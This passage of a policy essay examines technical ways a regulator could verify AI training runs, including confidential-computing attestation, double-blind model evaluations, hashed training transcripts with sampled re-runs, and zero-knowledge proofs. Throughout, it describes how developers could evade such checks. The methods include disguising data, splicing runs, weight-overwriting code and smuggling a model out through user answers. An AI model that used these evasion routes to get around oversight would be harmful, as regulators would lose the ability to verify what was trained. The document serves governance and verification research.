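A dataset that was 51 percent biological would measure 49.4 percent and pass. This error hardly matters when the limit is one half, but a check with a limit of 1 percent would not work, because a dataset with no biological data would measure 2 percent and fail.

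Deliberate evasion is harder to handle than honest error. The developer has read the program, so it can test its data beforehand and disguise whatever the program would catch, for instance by writing DNA in different letters. Trask and colleagues propose a way to keep part of a program secret, which might help. The owner hides the sensitive lines, and software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. A regulator could hide its detection rules this way, but the developer would then have to accept a verdict based on rules it had not seen.

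### Proving that the model was trained on that data

A developer could also submit one dataset for inspection and train on another. To prevent this, the training itself has to run on protected hardware, and something has to connect it to the inspected data. Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system that does this with signed statements about each stage of the work. In the example, the regulator would need three of them:

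- Preparation: the agreed software turned raw dataset A into tokenized dataset B.
- Composition: no more than half of dataset A is biological.
- Training: a run on dataset B, with certain hyperparameters, produced model C.

Each statement identifies the datasets, settings and model by their hashes, so the regulator can check that they fit together without seeing any of them. The preparation statement lets the program inspect the data before the developer converts it into numbers, and the hardware confirms that the developer used the agreed conversion. The regulator has to make sure that the conversion software does not quietly drop most of the non-biological text.

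Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where somebody could replace a file between the check and the training. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the training program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so the system turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together. The product is the same in any order, but it changes if a record is missing, altered or repeated, because the system counts every reading.

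In this example, if the developer trained on the biological records ten times and the others once, biological data would make up 83 percent of what the model learned from, although it was only 33 percent of the dataset. The regulator would notice because the product would not match the product for the inspected data.

The researchers tested the system on one H100 with an Intel host processor. Training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a collection of novels took 425 minutes with the record-by-record hashing and 401 without, an increase of 6 percent. Fine-tuning three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3 percent longer. Hashing added a larger share of time when the program only calculated statistics about the dataset, as a regulator's check would. That job took 577 minutes instead of 332, an increase of 74 percent, but such a job needs so little computation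 that the total is still small. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds for each record of 1,024 tokens. The 2.4 trillion tokens in the example would therefore need about 1,600 hours on a single processor core, or 16 hours on 100 cores, plus the time to classify the records.

These statements describe one training run and cannot rule out another. The developer could train model C further on viral genomes using an unprotected machine, or train a separate model elsewhere. If the developer sold the new model, the regulator could find that the model's hash did not match C's. If the developer kept it private, the regulator would have to rely on other evidence, such as billing records showing chip-hours that no statement accounts for.

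### Trials on finished models

Most practical trials have tested finished models instead of training data, but the two sides have the same difficulty. A developer does not want to hand over its model's weights, and an evaluator does not want to hand over its questions, because the developer could then train the model to answer them.

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried a protected H100 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. GPT-2 stood in for the secret model, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the secret test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that writing the code, agreeing on it and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The machine ran for 71 seconds of that. The trial showed that two organizations could complete the procedure, but neither had a secret at risk.

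*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) added a way for the public to use the results. After a test, the protected machine publishes a signed statement in a public log that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A person who later uses the model on protected hardware can confirm that it is the one that was tested. This would stop a company from submitting a safe model for testing and then selling a different one.

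Their prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines without GPUs. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic language. It answered 51.4 percent of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It was also much slower, at 1.84 tokens a second compared with 202 on the GPU.

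By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, a protected processor cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and a GPU $0.12, or about 48 times as much for the protected processor. They summarize the cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure compares the GPU with an unprotected processor. Most of the 48-fold difference came from not using a GPU, so it is a poor guide to what protection costs today.

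The choice of Nitro also weakens the argument about collusion, because Amazon is both the cloud provider and the hardware maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several companies' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy, but a flaw in any one of the machines could expose the model and the questions.

Google DeepMind took part in the first trial with real secrets on both sides, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27. AVERI, an institute that works on independent AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google does not publish, on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, supplied by MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as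 weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

The announcement states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report gives reasons for some caution. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because Gemini's software uses Google's own functions and rewriting it with public ones would have been too much work. AVERI accepted the arrangement anyway. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact operating system build. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so Google was the model's owner, the cloud provider and part of the verification process. The protection is considerably better than a promise not to keep logs, but AVERI still had to trust Google in several places.

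Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing speed. These might be easier for a regulator than for these evaluators, because it could submit one standard program for public review and then use it for every developer. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

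### The cost in speed

Confidential computing barely slows a GPU's calculations. *The Serialized Bridge*, a 2026 study, measured matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300 at 99.8 percent of normal speed. Almost all the slowdown comes from moving encrypted data and instructions between chips, so it varies with the workload.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the most detailed measurements, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Their company, Confidential.ai, has an interest in showing low overhead, but they also report high figures.

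| Job | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with standard software | One B200 | 34–39% lower output |
| Inference with modified software | One B200 | Usually under 1% lower output |
| Inference with a 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | Eight B200s | About 3% lower output |
| Inference with a 397-billion-parameter model (Nvidia's test) | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% lower output |
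| Training in 16-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | 11–13% more time |
| Training in 8-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | 24% more time |

The large gap between the first two rows comes from software. With the protection on, each instruction to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer to send, and the GPU has to wait while each new token is copied back to the host processor. Programmers can reduce these delays by bundling many instructions together and copying tokens in the background. Engineers have begun adding such changes to the standard software, but a customer that rents a protected machine without these changes could lose a third of its output.

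Training is harder to speed up. The GPUs have to exchange intermediate results at every step, and Asad and Grunseid do not expect software to recover the time spent encrypting that traffic. For the earlier example of a $164 million run with 10^26 operations, an extra 11 to 13 percent would be $18 million to $21 million, far more than the cost of storing every checkpoint. A developer might pay that to protect a valuable model from theft, but probably not just to answer a regulator's question.

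The estimate assumes that the slowdown stays the same across thousands of machines, which none of these studies measured. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a paper from April 2026, calls scale the central limitation of this approach. Its statement that protected GPUs could not work in groups was already out of date, because Blackwell allows groups of eight. But even the small biological run would be slow on one server. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, eight B200s would need about 263 days for 10^23 operations, compared with 231 days without protection, so most developers would use several servers.

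Protected GPUs in different servers cannot use the fast direct connection that large training runs normally depend on, so their data has to go through the host processors at both ends. The updates for the 41-billion-parameter model in the training test come to about 82 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 10 gigabytes for each of the eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted path between GPU and host at between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second. Sending the updates out and bringing the combined result back would therefore take roughly two to six seconds, in a training step that otherwise lasts 16 seconds. Software could avoid some of this delay by continuing to calculate during the transfer.

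Newer hardware may help. Nvidia says in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a whole rack of GPUs at nearly full speed, but it gives no measurements in that document. Host processors and GPUs that support a newer connection standard will also be able to exchange encrypted data without bounce buffers. Training could instead run at full speed on ordinary hardware, with protected processors repeating samples of the work afterwards. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, another 2026 paper, proposes this for fine-tuning.

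### Who has the machine, and who has a reason to lie

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat some of these protections. Nvidia's design covers basic physical attacks but explicitly excludes sophisticated ones, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their security analysis. Scher and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-funded government.

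How much this matters depends on who owns the data center. A developer that rents machines has a reason to fake the answer to a regulator's question but no physical access to the chips. The provider has access but usually little reason to help a customer cheat, so the developer would have to bribe someone at the provider or break in. Several leading AI companies train models in their own data centers, which gives them both the motive and the access. For them, a regulator would also need safeguards such as cameras, seals or on-site inspectors.

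A forger could also extract the secrets from a chip outside the provider's data center and use them to sign false statements. The regulator could make this harder by accepting statements only from chips that the provider confirms are in its data center. The provider would then help with the inspection without seeing any of the customer's content.

### More secrecy and better answers

Besides blocking memory scans, confidential computing hides many measurements from the provider. In this mode, Nvidia's chips switch off their detailed performance counters and give the provider's management systems only basic information about the card's health. Telemetry classifiers would lose most of their readings, though a sensor on the power cable would still work in some form. An agreed program inside the machine could make up for the lost readings by reading the measurements there and sending out only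 a signed label, such as "training".

Confidential computing also helps customers keep their data from a government. A provider without the key could not hand over readable memory, and Lu extends her privacy argument about encrypted data to customers who use the technology. So a regulator that did nothing while developers adopted it would know less than before.

A customer can use protected hardware to keep its work secret without agreeing to a check, so a government that wanted verified answers would probably have to require them. It could, for instance, make every developer above a certain number of chip-hours run a standard program and submit the signed result. The provider could identify these developers from its billing records, and the regulator could see who had submitted nothing. Unlike restrictions on confidential machines, this requirement would leave honest developers protected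 against theft.

This would also partly answer the objection that lists grow over time, because changing the checking program changes its hash, and the customer's keys stay locked until the customer accepts the new version. If the law required developers to accept new versions in order to rent the machines, they could still see exactly what the government had added, but they could refuse only by training elsewhere.

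## Storing short digital fingerprints of a training run instead of its contents

A check inside protected hardware slows the training run, and the developer has to set it up before the run starts. A developer can instead train on ordinary machines, record hashes of its work along the way, and prove months later what it did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University proposed such a system for enforcing rules on large training runs. The full system is still only a design, but researchers have since built and tested several of its parts.

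The system uses hashes as commitments. A developer that hands over the hash of a file cannot later pass off a different file as the original, because the hashes would not match. Whoever holds the hash of a large file cannot use it to work out what the file contains.

### From the chip to the inspector

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware briefly freeze the chip at random moments, copy those weights to storage the developer controls, and compute a hash of the copy. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can change, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspector trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before a copy was made. Attestation could confirm that the chip was running the right firmware.

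The developer keeps what Shavit calls a training transcript, which consists of the code and hyperparameters, the training data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints. Shavit mostly assumes the developer owns the chips. On rented machines, the provider could collect the chips' hashes while the customer kept the transcript, so the provider would never hold readable workload-level information.

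An inspection would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer reports the hashes its chips have recorded, along with hashes of the matching transcripts.
2. The inspector examines a random sample of chips to confirm the recorded hashes and look for tampering.
3. The inspector chooses some segments, which are stretches of training between two checkpoints.
4. The developer loads the files for those segments into a "trusted cluster", a small group of machines that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage.
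5. The cluster hashes the files and confirms that they match the hashes the developer reported.
6. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint of each segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the second.
7. The cluster runs the agreed tests on the data, hyperparameters or finished model, and outputs only the results.

Re-running the segments shows that the transcript is genuine. The tests in the last step then show whether the developer followed the rules, for instance by estimating from a random sample how much of the data was biological.

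### Petabytes for the developer, kilobytes for the inspector

At two bytes per parameter, one snapshot of a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes. A hash commonly takes up 32 bytes, whatever the size of the file. For 1,000 snapshots:

weights: 1,000 × 2 terabytes = 2 petabytes

hashes: 1,000 × 32 bytes = 32 kilobytes

Shavit's chips would record more hashes than this because each chip hashes its own part of the model. If each of 38,000 chips took a snapshot every ten days on average, a 90-day run would produce about 342,000 hashes, which would take up only 11 megabytes.

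The hashes are useless unless someone keeps the files they were computed from. To re-run a segment, the developer needs full checkpoints, not just the weights, and storing 1,000 of them costs about $315,000 a month at the price used earlier. Hashing therefore saves the developer no storage, but it means the inspector and the provider don't need to keep copies.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way for the developer to keep less. After each pass through the training data, its system combines the hashes of all the checkpoints into one hash and keeps only the segments drawn for checking. But an inspector who becomes suspicious a year later cannot choose new segments.

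### How many segments to re-run

If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a design for hashing all traffic that enters or leaves a data center. They calculate that if 0.1 percent of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of detecting false records.

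Sampling a large run can be expensive, even though the total number of segments does not appear in the formula, because the inspector has to pay to repeat the computing in each sampled segment. In the earlier example of a $164 million run, 1,000 checkpoints divide the run into segments that cost about $164,000 each to repeat.

| Segments re-run, out of 1,000 | Cost | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 5% are false | If 25% are false |
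|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6 million | 10% | 40% | 94% |
| 60 | $9.8 million | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | $49 million | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula slightly understates the chance of detection when the inspector never picks the same segment twice. With 300 checks and 1 percent of segments false, the actual chance is about 97 percent. The inspector would still have to repeat almost a third of the run. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than a 20 percent one.

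Small violations are the hardest to find. Each of the 1,000 segments in a run of 10^26 operations contains 10^23 operations, which was the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological data. If a developer did that much forbidden training in a single segment, an inspector would have to re-run 950 of the 1,000 segments for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

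Shorter segments would make each check cheaper. With 100,000 segments, 300 checks would cost about $492,000, but the developer would need 100 times as many checkpoints, and storing them would cost $31.5 million a month. A better compromise is to hash the weights often and save them rarely. If the inspector asks about a moment between two checkpoints, the developer can recompute the missing weights and use the hash to prove they are correct. This works only if the recomputed weights match the originals exactly.

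### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. If it adds 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 1,000, because it rounds away each 0.4 in turn. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

A GPU splits long sums into many parts and adds them in an order that suits its design. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), results can therefore differ between types of hardware, and even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently. A difference in the last digit of a single weight gives a completely different hash.

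For this reason, Shavit does not compare the hash of the re-run with the recorded hash. The recorded hash only proves that the developer has supplied the original checkpoint. The cluster then compares the re-run with the checkpoint itself and accepts a small difference. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud measure the difference roughly as:

error = distance between re-run and saved weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

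Honest developers will fail the check if the inspector accepts only a very small error, but a dishonest developer can hide changes within a limit that is too loose. Even a small allowance might be risky, because a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn eliminated numerical differences between kinds of chip by fixing the order of every sum. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s for about four weeks, hashing every step and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a different kind of chip, including an Apple one, and get exactly the same numbers.

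They put the cost at about five times that of ordinary training, excluding hashing. By their measurements, hashing raises it to nearly seven times, though they expect to remove most of this extra cost by hashing on the GPUs. Even a fivefold increase would raise the cost of a $164 million run to $820 million. Gensyn also published all its training data, so the project did not test whether a developer could pass such an audit while keeping its data private.

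Exact repetition on identical chips may be much cheaper. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that does this, supposedly with little loss of speed, and has used it with a leading model. An inspector could therefore build a trusted cluster for each common type of chip, as Shavit suggested.

### Forged histories

A developer could also invent a history that passes the re-run. In Shavit's simplest example, the developer claims that the weights in a snapshot were the random numbers training started from. He would prevent this by requiring developers to generate their starting weights with a known random number generator, so that an inspector can reproduce them.

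Shavit also suggests that developers submit a hash of their hyperparameters and data before training. They would not yet know which weights the run would produce or when the chips would record them, so they could hardly invent a false history leading to those weights. However, this method does not easily extend to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its own data during training.

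A developer could join parts of two genuine runs and present them as one. Almost every segment would pass, because the only false step would be at the join. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that random sampling would probably miss the join, and recommend applying a test that takes little compute to every segment.

Choi and colleagues developed such a test, based on their finding that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the developer's account is true, the model's errors on a segment's data should fall most sharply at the first checkpoint after training on that segment. The inspector can check this by running the model on a sample of the data, without retraining it. The checks added as little as 1.3 percent to the computing used for the original run, but the inspector needed access to the data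 and weights. In practice, the checks would also have to run in a trusted cluster.

The memorization test is better at detecting missing data than extra data. If a developer declares only its scientific papers and secretly adds viral genomes, the model will still have memorized the papers. Liu and Sharma criticize the test for this in *Training Witnesses* (2026). It is a serious weakness for a regulator looking for undeclared biological data.

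Liu and Sharma's system computes a fingerprint of the weights at every update and re-runs a random 1 percent of updates while training continues. It detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time when the amount was enough to corrupt a model, according to earlier research. It lengthened training by at most 19 percent for models with up to 2 billion parameters. The system does the re-runs on the developer's machines, so an inspector doesn't need a cluster. But the practical version relies on a deliberately obscured program that Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot alter or imitate. That assumption is a weak basis for enforcing a law against a company with good engineers, and protected hardware would probably be a stronger one.

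A developer can also cheat through the training code. Baker and colleagues describe code that ignores the training data and overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data file. If an inspector re-ran that code, the result would match perfectly. They propose requiring developers to divide their code into the standard parts of a training step and isolating each part, so that none can overwrite the weights directly. An inspector could look for disguised biological sequences by running statistical tests or having an AI model examine the data, but neither method is reliable yet.

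### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would make the trusted cluster unnecessary. It is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a certain hash came from training on data with another hash. An inspector could check the proof without seeing the model or data. A dishonest developer would have a negligible chance of passing the check with a false proof.

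The developer makes the proof by translating its calculations into equations and showing that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. This is far harder for training than for a single answer from a finished model. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, training takes much longer, each step depends on the ones before it, and many steps involve randomness.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every update from proofs of a single property of the training or its result. The table gives some current costs, with the fine-tuning figures taken from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and the others from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

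| What the developer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One full training step | Image network, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| One full training step | VGG11, the image network mentioned earlier, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| One fine-tuning step that changes only a small add-on | Language model | 17–31 seconds |
| A finished model's score on 512 tokens | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds |
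| A finished model's score on 512 tokens | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

If the 882-second figure grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one training step for a trillion-parameter model would take about 2.8 years. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that needs less than a second per step for 10 million parameters. By the same rough calculation, that system would need up to 28 hours per step for a trillion parameters. A large run has many thousands of steps. Developers could divide the work among many machines, but they would still have to pay for all of it.

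The options in the last two rows are much more practical, but they do not cover training. In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer first commits to its finished model, and the auditor then chooses the test text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer proves only how well the model predicts that text. If a model predicted unpublished viral genomes suspiciously well, a regulator would have reason to ask about its training data but would not know how much of that data was biological. The times may also be too low, because Liang and colleagues added up measurements of separate operations on artificial inputs instead of timing a complete proof.

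### Training that nobody declares

A developer could avoid questions about its transcript by never declaring the run. Telemetry classifiers like the one Rahman and Tajdari tested could help a provider notice an undeclared run. Shavit relies mainly on the random snapshots, because a chip used for secret training will eventually record a hash that matches no declared run.

The inspector only has to examine a sample of the chips. Shavit calculates that among 100,000 chips, 60 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations within 30 days of its end. A run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, would require 24,300 inspections a year. By the same formula, a run of 10^23 operations would require about 76,000, which is impractical. Baker and colleagues likewise limit their proposals to runs that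 use thousands of chips for several months, so neither scheme would catch the small biological runs discussed earlier.

The inspector also needs a complete list of chips. Shavit proposes an international register that begins at the few factories that can make them. A compute provider already has such a list for its own data centers, so the scheme would be easier to start there. But many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Some chips would also have to be exempt because they do other work, such as climate modeling, that the firmware cannot reliably distinguish from training.

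Verifiers can also check whether declared work accounts for all the computing a data center could have done. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could hide a run by exaggerating its other work, for instance by claiming to have repeated a job it ran only once.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building. It would hash all the traffic that passed through it, and the developer would keep the contents in case an inspector asked for them. A developer could still hide information in the answers its models sent to users. In the worst case the researchers consider, a developer with 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Nobody has built the device yet, but they expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months.

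### Who may demand the records

A government can require its own companies to keep records, as many already do for financial transactions, and punish those that don't. Shavit distinguishes this from inspecting another country's companies, which depends on a treaty and on that country's continued consent. In either case, Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, much as a financial auditor might.

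In the United States, the scheme would avoid some of the legal problems of making cloud providers search customers' data. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose, but doesn't stop developers from disclosing information about their own work. The Fourth Amendment could still limit compulsory inspections. As with prompts that customers store themselves, a court order to the provider would produce only hashes, not the files.

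The duty to keep records would also affect people who train small models. An inspector cannot tell from a hash whether it came from a student's experiment or a frontier model, so Shavit's scheme requires a transcript for every run on a sampled chip. A government could limit the burden by exempting some chips, but it would then have to make sure nobody combined them for a large run.

Between rival countries, the trusted cluster may be the biggest obstacle. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". In 2025, Baker and colleagues considered the technical methods promising but expected that determined governments could evade them until researchers made substantial progress. They thought countries could use whistleblower programs and staff interviews sooner, but were unsure how well these would work.

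### What the inspector still sees

If the cluster works as intended, the inspector never sees the code, data, hyperparameters or weights. The inspector learns how many chips the developer used and when those chips recorded snapshots, and can estimate the size and length of the run fairly well from this. The developer may also have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, to help the inspector choose segments to re-run. The cluster then reports whether the re-runs matched and whether the run followed the rules. A developer that fails either check faces an investigation, and may have to reveal much more to clear its name.

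Checking only a few segments limits how much training data enters the cluster, but it does not protect the model in the same way. If the cluster leaked a single checkpoint from near the end of the run, a thief would have almost the finished model.

A hash can reveal information about the original when the original is easy to guess. Developers choose from a fairly small range of learning rates, so an inspector who received the hash of a learning rate alone could hash every likely value and look for a match. Under Shavit's scheme, the developer also hashes individual pieces of training data, so an inspector could hash public documents to find out which ones the developer had used. The developer can prevent both kinds of guessing by adding a long, secret random number to each item before hashing it, and supplying that number only inside the trusted cluster.
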